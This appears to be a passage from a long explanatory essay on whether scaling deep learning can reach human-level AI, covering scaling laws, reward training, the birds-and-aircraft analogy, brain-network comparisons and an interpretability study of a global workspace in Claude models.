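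The formula also shows how to divide computation between network size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of any extra computation on a larger network. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase the number of weights and training tokens in equal proportion, and tested this by training a model called Chinchilla. It used the same amount of computation as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the weights and more than four times as many tokens. In this case, a forecast about loss led to a model that also did better on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a test with exam questions from many subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, over seven points higher than Gopher.

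The formula's constants were less reliable than the advice. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) used the positions and colours of dots in a published chart to recover data from 240 of the training runs. The published formula did not fit these data. It also implied that a model like Chinchilla should have about 70 training tokens per weight, although its designers had used 20. The causes included rounding and a fitting program that stopped too early. The new constants imply about 20 tokens per weight, which agrees with the other evidence.

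With these constants, the same two networks have losses of about 1.97 and 1.89. The estimated floor rises from 1.69 to 1.82, so Chinchilla's avoidable loss falls from about 0.25 to 0.16. Nobody can observe the floor directly, and a modest correction moved the estimate by 0.13, which is a reason for caution when using such formulas to judge how close a model is to perfect prediction.

Researchers still rely on scaling laws in 2026. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes loss as falling smoothly and predictably as computation, data and model size increase. It adds that training on 20 tokens per weight is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Developers often train a smaller model on far more text than that, because a smaller model costs less to run.

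The exact formula is less settled. *Skaling* (2026) combines the formulas of Kaplan and Hoffmann. On one large set of training runs, the combined formula's errors were less than half those of Hoffmann's when extrapolating to larger models or more data, but only slightly smaller for the most distant predictions. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines how quite different constants may fit the same results about equally well.

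A smooth loss curve also doesn't show that a network is becoming intelligent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes small networks trained to predict random walks, in which a point hops between 8,000 locations along randomly placed links. Their loss followed a power law too, although the data had no meaning and contained no power laws of its own. Scaling laws make training predictable, but connecting lower loss with thought requires a separate argument.

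### Whether good prediction requires understanding

Ilya Sutskever argued in a 2023 interview with Patel that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. He answered the objection that this is only statistics by asking what it would take for the statistics to be that good.

Suppose a post on a repair forum reads, "The kitchen lights go out whenever I run the kettle and the oven together, and come back when I reset the breaker. The cause is probably". A network that has only learned which words often occur near each other might continue with "the bulb", because posts about lights often mention bulbs. A network that represents how circuits work would continue with "an overload". Text contains many such passages on many subjects, and a network that models the subjects will predict the passages better. Training therefore favours such models,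 even though it doesn't explicitly require them. Experiments on the inner workings of trained networks are needed to establish whether they contain such models.

The argument is convincing for a perfect predictor, which would have to anticipate what an expert would write next in any situation that people write about. But training only reduces a real network's average error, and a network can have a low average error without having every ability.

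Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a difficult kind of reasoning, and a network that learns to do it raises the probability of the right token in those places from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Its loss on each of those tokens falls by about 6.2, but its average loss over all the text falls by only about 0.0006. The average would fall 16 times as much if the network made every correct token 1% more probable (from 0.200 to 0.202, for instance), and better knowledge of common phrases might be enough for that.

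Supporters can correctly reply that difficult reasoning makes up a growing share of what is left to learn as the easy gains run out. But 0.0006 is only a quarter of one per cent of Chinchilla's avoidable loss, even with the published constants. A later network could remove 99% of that loss and still be unable to do the reasoning. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers would need to check whether lower loss improves performance on tasks people care about, and that smooth improvement in loss might hide large changes in ability.

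An early post on the forum LessWrong, *larger language models may disappoint you*, accepted that loss would probably keep falling but doubted that this would lead to AGI. Its author expected larger models to produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning more and more easily while remaining weak at abstract reasoning itself. That forecast now looks too pessimistic about language models, since Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems have reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. But those systems received much more training after learning to predict text, so their success does not show that lower loss alone would have been enough.

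Another worry is that a network trained to imitate people could never surpass them. Sutskever disputed this when Patel raised it. He suggested asking a sufficiently capable network what a person of great insight and wisdom would do. Even if no such person exists, the network might be able to extrapolate the answer from what it has learned about ordinary people.

This is certainly possible in a modest form. If three doctors each diagnose a condition correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a network that learned to give the majority's answer would be right 78% of the time, more often than any of the doctors it learned from. But combining opinions cannot supply an idea that none of the doctors had, and Sutskever's extrapolation would require much more than combining opinions. Training by reward is another way to go beyond the examples, because the score depends on whether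 an answer is correct, not on whether somebody has already written it.

### How reward trains a reasoning model

When a program can check a language model's answers, a round of reward training often goes roughly like this:

1. The model writes eight attempts at the same mathematics problem, each with its intermediate steps.
2. A checking program gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to each wrong one. Suppose two attempts are correct, so the average score is 0.25.
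3. The training program subtracts the average from each score. The correct attempts now count as +0.75 and the wrong ones as −0.25.
4. Gradient descent makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and the tokens in the wrong attempts less probable.

A model can learn which reasoning steps are useful without anyone labeling the good ones. If checking a result by a second method tends to lead to correct answers, the model will do so more often after many rounds of training. Bengio and colleagues describe models trained on millions of chains of reasoning that the models themselves produced, and report particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science when models can write out steps before answering.

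If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem, so it must already succeed occasionally before reward can help. This is one reason researchers disagree about whether reward training gives a model new abilities or mainly makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

A model that solves a certain problem in 2% of its attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Suppose reward training raises its success rate to 80% per attempt. The improvement is enormous if each model gets one attempt but small if each gets 100, so someone who compares them over 100 attempts may conclude that the model already had the ability before reward training.

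The second comparison is informative, but it can overstate a model's ability. A language model gives almost every token some probability, so with an astronomical number of attempts it would write a correct proof of nearly any theorem by accident. That would not show that it had the ability to prove those theorems. When the answer is a small whole number, a model can also reach it by faulty reasoning. A fair test therefore has to limit the number of attempts and check the steps as well as the answers.

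Making each step more reliable can also make new tasks possible, even when the model could already do every step. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a chain of 20 steps only 12% of the time, if one mistake ruins the result. At 99% per step, it will complete the chain 82% of the time. Once the model can do that task, it may also begin to succeed occasionally on harder problems where it used to fail every time, and reward training can then start to work on those.

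AlphaGo Zero shows that reward can produce skills that no human example contained. But a program that plays against itself always has a winner to learn from, even when both sides play badly. A model working on an unsolved mathematics problem has no comparable signal if it never finds a solution. For a business plan or a poem, there may be no reliable program to check the result, so progress on checkable problems is only partial evidence about the rest of human work.

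### One learning method behind different systems

In *The New Associationism*, Daniel Rothschild argues that predicting text and learning from reward, which look like different ways to learn, rely on much the same method, as do systems that generate images. He calls this method supervised learning, by which he means using gradient descent to bring a network's outputs closer to given targets. The cases differ in how developers obtain the targets.

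The correct answers needed to train a language model are easy to obtain, because the next token is already in the text. For an image generator, developers add random noise to a photograph and train the network to predict the noise, which they know because they added it. To create a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time.

Training a network to play games takes more ingenuity, because a player may make 40 moves before learning who won. In temporal-difference learning, the network estimates the chance of winning from each position, and the training program adjusts each estimate towards the next one. If the network rates one position at 0.5 and the next at 0.7, the program raises the first estimate towards 0.7. It adjusts the last estimate in each game towards the actual result, and over many games these corrections spread back to the opening.

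Almost any kind of learning could be described as reducing some error. To avoid making an empty claim, Rothschild stresses that these particular reformulations worked in practice, while others have not. He notes that even with extensive data, networks do not recover Newton's laws from observations of objects that obey them.

If he is right, critics who once said that such learning could only handle simple pattern recognition underestimated it. His argument gives the case for direct descent something that scaling laws cannot, a working principle that already serves very different abilities. But he also acknowledges that the systems succeeded partly because of architectures that go well beyond classical associationism, the theory that minds learn by strengthening links between experiences. These include the convolutional network and the transformer, which uses attention to select which earlier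 tokens to draw on at each point. People, rather than the learning method, produced these architectures.

Rothschild also separates how a network learns from what it does afterwards. Gradual changes to the weights can produce a system that reasons quickly and flexibly, so a network trained by a simple method need not be simple itself. A shared learning method also does not show that a mind needs no built-in knowledge, since children may start with expectations about number or space and still learn by correcting errors.

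Even on a favourable reading of the record, each advance combined greater scale with an idea about how to structure a network or what to train it on. Supporters of this view must assume either that no further ideas of that importance are needed or that researchers will keep finding them.

### Whether data, money or diminishing returns will stop the trend

Critics often object that the trend will end before it reaches human level. The most obvious constraint is the supply of text. Bengio and colleagues estimate that there are about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text, compared with LeCun's figure of 30 trillion. The tenfold increase in the calculation above would require 14 trillion. Larger networks cannot fully make up for a shortage, because the formula has a separate term for data. With Hoffmann's published constants, a network of unlimited size trained on 14 trillion tokens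 would still have a loss of about 1.78.

Developers have other sources of training data. Bengio and colleagues estimate that video could supply at least 100 times as many tokens as text, although a single frame carries less meaning than a paragraph. Models can also generate their own training data in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and discard the wrong ones. Without such checks, errors may build up from one generation of models to the next, a failure known as model collapse.

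Electricity and chips seem less likely to stop the trend before 2030. The largest training runs by then would need 4 to 16 gigawatts. Bengio and colleagues think planned construction in the United States could probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts. They also think chip production could allow 100,000 times as much training computation as GPT-4 used, which is ten times what the current trend requires. They are less sure that investors will keep paying. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as scaling laws predicted, which suggests that a predictable improvement isn't always worth its price.

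Scaling brings diminishing returns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) emphasises that because the exponents are small, even very large increases in computation may reduce the loss only modestly. But people care about what a model can do rather than its loss, and a small reduction in errors can make a long task feasible, as in the 20-step example. Training methods are also improving. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach the same performance falls by a factor of about three each year, with a plausible range from two to six. At a factor of three, in a little over four years an improvement that now needs 100 times as much computation as today's models would need only as much as they do. That saving depends on new ideas as well as bigger computers, and the ideas may not keep coming.

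Scaling laws describe patterns in past results that may not continue. Bengio and colleagues consider anything from a standstill to systems comparable to human remote workers plausible for 2030. If the trend stopped because investors lost interest, that would not show whether larger networks could have reached human level. There would be much better evidence that the method lacks something if the same weaknesses persisted while developers kept increasing scale.

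Sutskever now worries about a weakness of this kind. Even in 2023 he told Patel that next-token training would go very far, but that AGI would probably not take exactly that form. He expected it to combine several existing ideas. By November 2025 he was saying that the field was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research, and he complained that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (Patel 2025, *Ilya Sutskever*). This is a significant concession from someone who did so much to make networks larger. But he has not given up on trained models. His company, Safe Superintelligence, plans to build one that keeps learning after its release, according to the same interview.

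## What the comparison with birds and aircraft shows

Aircraft fly without feathers, and hardly any of them flap their wings. An artificial mind might likewise differ from a brain in most of its parts and still do the same work. The comparison does not show how far engineers have got, so someone who accepts it can agree or disagree with Sutskever about how much current networks lack. Writers have used it to argue that human-level AI may be near, that it is very far away, and that imitating people is the wrong goal. They mostly disagree about which part of the history of flight resembles deep learning.

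### How far engineers copied birds

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a machine should try to pass for a person in written conversation. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Hayes and Ford criticized this as a goal for their field, comparing it to asking for a flying machine that nobody could tell from a bird.

Early inventors attached beaks to their machines and built wings that flapped, and one obtained a US patent for a flying suit covered in feathers. Hayes and Ford consider this reasonable, because the inventors did not know what kept a bird in the air, and the beak might have been essential for balance. By their account, flight advanced quickly once engineers stopped imitating nature and set functional goals. The Wright brothers treated power, lift, balance and steering as separate problems, and used box kites and vertical fins to solve them. Experiments with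 artificial wings led to the idea of the airfoil, the curved cross-section that produces lift, and only then could people recognise one in a gull's wing. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make the same point in their standard AI textbook, where they remark that aeronautical engineers do not try to build machines that pigeons would mistake for other pigeons.

Otto Lilienthal and the Wright brothers copied only the features of birds that they thought mattered. Lilienthal, whose glider flights encouraged the Wrights, based his wings on bird anatomy. Wilbur Wright wrote in 1900 that buzzards seemed to regain their balance by twisting their wing tips, and the brothers controlled their aircraft by twisting its wings.

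Deep learning developed much as aircraft did. Convolutional networks simplify a structure that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the visual system of cats, where successive layers of cells respond to increasingly complex shapes. Backpropagation did not come directly from neuroscience, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). Engineers have since moved further from biology. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* calls transformers surprisingly powerful and very unlike brains, because they lack internal dynamics and cannot tell time.

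Hayes and Ford thought a truly human-like program "would be nearly useless", and wanted machines that extend human abilities, as hydraulic power extends muscles. They did not conclude that a human-level machine was on its way, but their history does support the more limited point that differences between networks and brains are not by themselves an objection to networks.

### What would play the part of lift

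Aircraft and birds belong together because the same physics holds both of them up. The lift on a wing is

*L* = ½ρ*v*²*SC*,

where ρ is the density of the air, *v* the speed, *S* the area of the wing, and *C* a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. A gliding gull might weigh 1 kg, have 0.2 square metres of wing and fly at 11 metres a second through air with a density of 1.2 kg per cubic metre. To support its weight of 9.8 newtons it needs

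*C* = 9.8 ÷ (½ × 1.2 × 11² × 0.2) ≈ 0.67.

A 330,000 kg jumbo jet with 525 square metres of wing cruises at about 250 metres a second through air a third as dense. The same calculation gives a *C* of about 0.49. The jet is 330,000 times heavier than the gull, but the same equation applies to both, with similar values of *C*.

Nobody has an equation for intelligence like the one for lift. Saying that networks are to brains as aircraft are to birds assumes that networks and brains share some principle that corresponds to lift, and the comparison supports a shared lineage only if such a principle exists. The other parts of the comparison are easier to match, though none of the matches is secure.

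| In flight | Possible counterpart in AI | Why the match is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Wing | A network whose connections change with experience | Nobody knows which features of the brain's wiring matter |
| Lift | A working principle that networks and brains share | There are several candidates, none of them established |
| Engine power for its weight | Computing power, which allows larger networks and longer training | Something else may be the main obstacle |
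| Control | Whatever keeps a system on course through a long task, such as goals and memory | The Wrights solved control within a few years, and AI developers may not |
| Feathers and flapping | Chemical signals and other details of living nerve cells | Some of these details may turn out to be necessary |

Balloons show how comparing only results could mislead. They carried people from 1783, 120 years before the Wrights' first powered flight. A balloon rises because it weighs less than the air it displaces, so the wing equation doesn't apply to it. Two men crossed the English Channel by balloon in 1785, and Louis Blériot crossed it by aeroplane in 1909. Someone who recorded only the arrivals would have put the two crossings in one category, even though the balloon went where the wind took it and a larger one would have done the same.

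A supporter of deep learning can compare current networks to the Wright Flyer, which was crude but used the right principle, while a critic can compare them to a balloon, which flies on a different principle. The analogy favours neither side, so both need evidence about how networks and brains work.

### Two arguments from the engine

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares earlier AI to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the breakthrough in engine power for a given weight that made powered flight possible. He expects deep learning to change ordinary life as much as aircraft did. But he compares achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which winged aircraft will never do, however much engineers improve them. Rockets can reach it, but they work by different principles, although they share some technology with aircraft.

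This is a better argument than the one about the monkey and the tree, because people improved aircraft for a century. It also allows for some shared lineage, in history and components if not in principle. But Brooks admits that he held his beliefs first and then looked for an analogy to fit them, so the analogy explains his view without adding evidence for it. Aircraft cannot reach the Moon because wings need air, but Brooks does not identify anything that trained networks need and will run out of before they reach human level.

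Brooks is more persuasive about how little anyone knows. He points out that for planets of the same density, surface gravity is proportional to diameter, so spaceflight would be harder from a larger Earth. The effect is dramatic. A low orbit around the Earth requires a speed of about 7.9 kilometres a second, and a good chemical rocket expels its exhaust at about 4.4. Without air resistance and other losses, the rocket would need a launch mass of

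*e*^(7.9/4.4) ≈ 6 tonnes

for every tonne that reaches orbit. If the Earth were twice as wide, the required speed would double and the figure would rise to about 36 tonnes. If it were four times as wide, the figure would be about 1,300. Two centuries ago nobody could have said whether chemical rockets would be enough, and Brooks thinks researchers today are equally ignorant about human-level AI. That is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, including his own prediction that it will take a very long time.

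In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo compares human-level AI with the first powered flight instead of a journey to the Moon, and asks what determined when that flight happened. His research assistant collected figures for the power and weight of historical engines. These showed steady improvement, and powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane but not the decade in which it was invented.

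He suggests that the size of a network and the length of its training may have the same role in AI. The milestone would be enough computing power to train a network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime. He argues that more power increases the number of designs that work, so inventors need less ingenuity to find one. He doesn't claim that it rescues a bad design, and says that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with an engine a hundred times stronger.

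Samuel Langley's aircraft crashed as it left its catapult in December 1903, nine days before the Wrights flew, even though its engine produced roughly four times as much power for its weight as theirs. A good engine was therefore not sufficient. But the Wrights then succeeded with a much worse one, which fits Kokotajlo's claim that once engines were good enough, somebody would soon solve the remaining problems.

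Kokotajlo calls the case of flight weak evidence and would like to see a study of other inventions that had a model in nature. His engine data are also incomplete. Many of the figures for steam power use the weight of a whole locomotive, which makes steam engines look worse than they were.

Kokotajlo's milestone is also hard to locate. He estimated that the largest network at the time of his essay was about a thousandth the size of the human brain. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so a brain-sized network would have 100 trillion weights if each connection counts as one weight. But Quanta Magazine reports that a deep network needs between five and eight layers to match the complexity of a single living nerve cell. If a connection in the brain does more computation than a weight, the milestone is farther away. Kokotajlo accepts that this may be the case, and he deliberately left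 "size" undefined.

### Which missing properties matter

Hayes and Ford observe that no aircraft can land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea. A sceptic could add that aircraft don't build nests, find their own food or repair themselves, and wrongly conclude that engineers are nowhere near achieving flight. People sometimes argue about AI in this way, listing things the brain has and networks lack, and treating the length of the list as a measure of how far networks are from human-level AI.

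Kokotajlo explains that such a list shows little because evolution would have produced an intricate brain even if a large, simple network could do the same work. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and make birth even more difficult, and a childhood ten times longer would give a young animal many more chances to die before reproducing. Evolution would therefore tend to favour instincts and specialised circuits that reduce the brain size and experience an animal needs. Many of these may make animals pursue survival and reproduction but contribute little to their intelligence.

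Probability makes the argument clearer. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that a large, simple network would be enough for human-level AI. She then learns how complicated the brain is. If a brain would be this complicated with 99% probability in a world where simple networks are enough, and with 100% probability in a world where they are not, her estimate should fall only to

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 1) ≈ 49.7%.

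The discovery hardly changes her mind because she should have expected it in either case.

Kokotajlo therefore proposes that anyone who points to a missing property must show both that the machine needs it and that developers will not obtain it fairly soon after they have large enough networks and enough training. An objection to aircraft based on energy efficiency would have failed the first requirement, because aircraft can fly despite burning far more fuel than birds. An objection based on control would have failed the second, because control was essential but the Wrights worked out how to achieve it.

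The brain's power consumption is a similar case. A machine that needed a thousand times as much power could still do a scientist's work if someone paid for the electricity. The importance of biological detail is harder to judge. Quanta Magazine reports that, in preliminary work, the neuroscientist Srikanth Ramaswamy and his team found that networks learned better when their artificial neurons fired at different rates. This suggests that some features engineers have left out are useful, though they may not be necessary.

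Kokotajlo applies his test to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world drastically. Such a system could be worse than people at many things. Human-level AI is a stricter standard, and a system that had already transformed the economy could fail to meet it because of a weakness in learning.

### How much a child and a model need to learn

People learn from far less data than language models do. Estimates of how much speech children hear vary widely between families, but at 15,000 words a day a child would hear about 5.5 million words a year, and 55 million by the age of ten. Chinchilla, the 2022 model described in the previous section, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is roughly a trillion words, or about 19,000 times as many as the child would have heard by ten.

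The gap is real, but the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. The model's training text includes law, organic chemistry and computer code in dozens of languages, which a ten-year-old hasn't read. The child also learns by looking, touching and talking to people, and LeCun's estimate of visual input suggests that a word count leaves out much of what the child takes in.

Children also start with a brain that evolution has shaped. It is unclear whether to count that as training, and Quanta Magazine describes the same difficulty with comparisons of energy use. The human genome has about three billion letters, each carrying at most two bits, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes. The 70 billion weights of a model like Chinchilla take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Evolution therefore can't have given children anything like the contents of a trained language model, but it could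 have given them a much better way of learning.

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests how much of the gap comes from the way developers train their models. It limits entrants to 100 million words, an amount meant to be comparable with what a child has heard by early adolescence. The organisers reported that the first year's winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The tests covered grammar and the understanding of fairly short texts, which is far from all of language, let alone all intellectual work. Still, the results suggest that part of the gap exists because developers with plenty of text have had little reason to use less.

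Kokotajlo sketches a stronger argument from data efficiency. Plenty of data exist for driving a lorry or answering calls, but much less for running a company or designing a new kind of chip. A slow learner in such a job would make expensive mistakes, and its knowledge might be out of date by the time it had enough experience. Networks learn from less data as they grow, but if the trend continues, they may still be much less data-efficient than people even when they are far larger. Kokotajlo says he would find this argument convincing if its claims were true, but he made them up as plausible examples, had not verified them, and suspected that some were false.

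Human-level AI easily meets the first half of his test, because learning new work is part of what the term means. It is less clear whether efficient learning is hard to obtain. A trained model with fixed weights can still pick up a new notation from a few examples in its input. An accountant who learns new software in a week likewise draws on decades of earlier experience. The fairest comparison may therefore be between an adult and a trained model that are both starting an unfamiliar job, rather than between a child and a training run.

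Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the two kinds of learner differ in origin as well as speed. In October 2025, responding to Sutton's interview with Patel, he wrote that developers are summoning ghosts, not building animals. He explained in a later interview, which Willison quotes, that evolution made animals, whereas language models come from "imitation of humans and the data that they've put on the Internet".

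*The man who summoned ghosts*, an online account of Karpathy's career, presents him as saying that ghosts are to animals as planes are to birds. *speaking with ghosts*, by lnebres, quotes him more fully and shows that he wrote only that this was possible. He also thought that developers might gradually make their ghosts more like animals, or that the two might stay permanently different, with the ghosts still changing the world.

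Developers train language models on what people have produced, whereas the Wrights did not build their aircraft by fitting it to recordings of birds in flight. A language model may therefore resemble a human mind because it has learned to imitate one, even if the two do not share a principle that any intelligent system would need.

### Comparing network activity with brain activity

An artificial neuron is a very rough copy of a living one. Quanta Magazine describes a maggot's stretch-detecting nerve cell, which has 130 inputs and 200 outputs. The cell fires faster the more the maggot stretches, so its signal conveys how much the maggot is stretching, not just whether it is. Brains also contain chemicals that spread widely and change how whole groups of cells behave over seconds or minutes. If networks and brains share a principle, it must not depend on any of these details.

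Neuroscientists look for similarities between neural networks and brains by comparing their activity. They show the same pictures to a network and an animal, and record the outputs of the network's neurons and the firing of the animal's nerve cells. They then fit a formula that predicts each cell's response as a weighted sum of the network's outputs, and test it on new pictures. If the predictions are good, information in the network is arranged similarly to information in the part of the brain they recorded.

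In 2014, Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues trained networks to recognise objects and compared them with cells in a high-level visual area of monkeys' brains. Networks that were better at recognising objects generally predicted the cells' responses better, although nobody had trained them on brain recordings. The best network accounted for about half of the variation in those responses that any model could have explained.

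Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found something similar for language in 2021, using 43 language models and brain recordings of people reading or hearing sentences. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to match the brain better. Quanta Magazine reports that Ev Fedorenko, who worked on that study, and her team have since found that different networks resemble both one another and the brain, which they call "universality of representation". One would expect this if certain problems have only a few good solutions and both evolution and training find them, as birds and aircraft both have airfoils.

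Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected in 2022 that good predictions of brain responses do not show that a network and a brain use the same method. If most of the faces in a set of pictures are pink and few of the other objects are, a network that detects pink could predict the responses of a nerve cell that detects faces. Showing a green face and a pink teapot would distinguish the network from the cell, but testing on more pictures of the original kind would not. Bowers and colleagues argued that networks do badly in controlled psychological experiments like this. For example, people recognise objects mainly by shape, whereas many networks rely heavily on texture.

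The evidence from language has a similar weakness. In 2024, Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed some of the recordings from the 2021 study. Brain activity changes slowly, so two measurements taken close together are alike whatever the person is reading. Earlier analyses had split the data at random, which often put one measurement in the fitting set and its neighbour in the test set. With that split, a simple measure of closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did. When the researchers avoided random splits, the length and position of sentences and the meanings of individual words explained most of the models' remaining predictive success in the recordings they studied most closely.

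A 2025 study by Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues suggests that the resemblance is also limited to part of what language models do. They followed models through training and found that the match with the brain's language areas rose mainly as the models learned grammar. The models' reasoning and knowledge of the world kept improving, but those gains were more weakly related to the match.

Together, these studies make it plausible that networks and brains share a principle for recognising objects and for some aspects of language. Reasoning matters more for human-level AI, but the studies provide much less evidence that networks and brains reason in the same way.

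### A shared workspace in language models

The closest evidence about reasoning comes from a test of global workspace theory, which is influential but disputed. It holds that many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel outside awareness. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that many of these processes can read from. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts the circuits that adjust a reader's posture, which the reader cannot describe, with a deliberate plan about where to go shopping.

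Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. For every token it reads or writes, a model keeps a long list of numbers, which each layer updates in turn. The researchers measured how a small change to this list would affect the model's tendency to produce each word, immediately or later, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts. If a change in a certain direction raises the score for "rugby" by 3 in one text, raises it by 1 in another and lowers it by 1 in a third, the average effect is +1. Averaging tends to cancel effects that depend on the peculiarities of one text, which leaves the directions that generally make the model more likely to say "rugby".

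This procedure gives the researchers a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. By checking which directions are active, they can read a short list of words that the model is not necessarily about to say. They call the patterns made from a few of these directions the J-space.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The "soccer" direction was active just before the answer, and when they replaced it with the "rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". To test whether these directions have a special role, they divided the model's representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space, which typically made up only 6–7% of the variation, and the part outside it. Swapping the part inside the J-space for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the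 part outside it, adjusted to the same strength, did so in 5%.

The model could also hold something in the J-space while doing another task. The researchers told it to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", "nine" became active in one layer and "seven" in a later one, although neither appeared in the copied sentence. When they told a model to ignore a topic, the topic was less active than when they told it to concentrate on it, but more active than when they didn't mention it. People have the same trouble when told not to think of a white bear.

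Much of the model's processing took place outside the J-space. The model could continue a story in the past tense whether or not "past" was active there, and "past" became active only if the model was asked when the events happened. With the J-space suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

Gurnee and colleagues built their method to find words the model might say, so some connection with what the model reports was expected. The method did not guarantee that the same directions would take part in silent arithmetic, which makes that result more informative. The method also misses many concepts that take more than one token to express.

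The model's workspace also differs from the one in the theory. In the brain, information enters the workspace and returns to the specialised processes through signals that circulate repeatedly. A transformer passes information once from its first layer to its last for each token, and has no obviously separate processors for different kinds of input. The researchers also do not know whether anything in the model corresponds to the sudden burst of activity that occurs when information enters the brain's workspace. They therefore claim that the two are similar in function but only partly similar in structure, and they take no position on whether the model has experiences.

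Anthropic studied its own models, which is a reason to want outside checks. According to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the company invited comments from several experts, including two neuroscientists who had helped develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say they discussed the work with one of Anthropic's researchers over several rounds, and that the report changed partly in response to their questions. This is more scrutiny than many company papers receive, but other groups still need to repeat the experiments. Readouts for open-source models are already online, so those groups can start without access to Claude.

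The finding is the best candidate so far for a principle of reasoning that brains and networks share. Nobody designed a workspace into Claude, but training could plausibly produce one because it saves repeated work. Once a system writes an intermediate result in a common format, many other processes can use it without each working it out again. That advantage would apply to both nerve cells and computer chips.

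But a language model learns from text written by people who, if the theory is right, have such a workspace. People write down what they were thinking about, what they tried to ignore and how they worked something out, and a model may acquire a similar organisation just by imitating this text. To separate the two explanations, researchers could look for a workspace in networks trained only on video or on games they play against themselves, though they would need a different method because this one depends on words.

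### Judging a machine by its performance

If we judge an aircraft only by whether it flies, perhaps we should judge a mind only by what it can do. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that current language models already have human-level intelligence by reasonable standards. According to Johnson, who described their argument for the university, they regard the human brain as one cognitive architecture among others. They do not require a machine to be perfect, master every subject or have a body. Stephen Hawking, for example, was considered no less intelligent for interacting with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

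Chen and his co-authors assess performance at three levels. The lowest requires adequate conversation. In a 2025 version of Turing's test, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the actual humans as human. The next level requires expert work, such as achieving gold-medal results in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and his co-authors think leading models have reached the first two levels, and that nobody should demand the third, because very few people reach it.

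*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a reply in *Nature*, argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, but engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting tokens. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do without appealing to intelligence. Before accepting that a system has general intelligence, he would want evidence that the known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour.

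Bergen's standard is too strict, because no machine could meet it. Engines and wings fully explain how an aircraft stays up, and it is still flying. If neuroscientists one day fully explained the brain, people would still be intelligent. The term "token prediction", like "pattern recognition" in the broad sense, also does not specify what methods a model has learned. Bergen himself says that researchers lack a detailed account of how a model's abilities emerged.

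Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a stronger objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. Different processes can produce the same answers, so matching answers do not show that a system has the flexibility people associate with intelligence. They mention that pigeons learned to pick out photographs of people, but nobody takes this as proof that pigeons can reason flexibly about anything else.

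In one experiment, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdict. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models usually gave a confident answer. Someone who compared only the final verdicts would have missed this difference, which matters to anyone who relies on the models when evidence is scarce.

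A defender of Chen and his co-authors can fairly answer that this is itself a difference in performance, which a wider test would have caught. But no set of tests covers every situation a human-level system would face. Knowing how a system reaches its answers helps predict what it will do in untested situations, just as someone who knew how balloons work could have predicted, before any trial, that Blériot's aeroplane would do better against the wind.

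## Whether scaling produces new abilities

Larger networks have gained abilities that their developers didn't set out to teach, and people often cite these in reply to the claim that progress in deep learning is merely incremental. It is slightly misleading to say that nobody trained the networks for these abilities, since a language model's training text contains sums, for example. Researchers were surprised that small networks seemed to learn nothing from these sums, while larger ones could suddenly add.

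### The jumps that researchers reported in 2022

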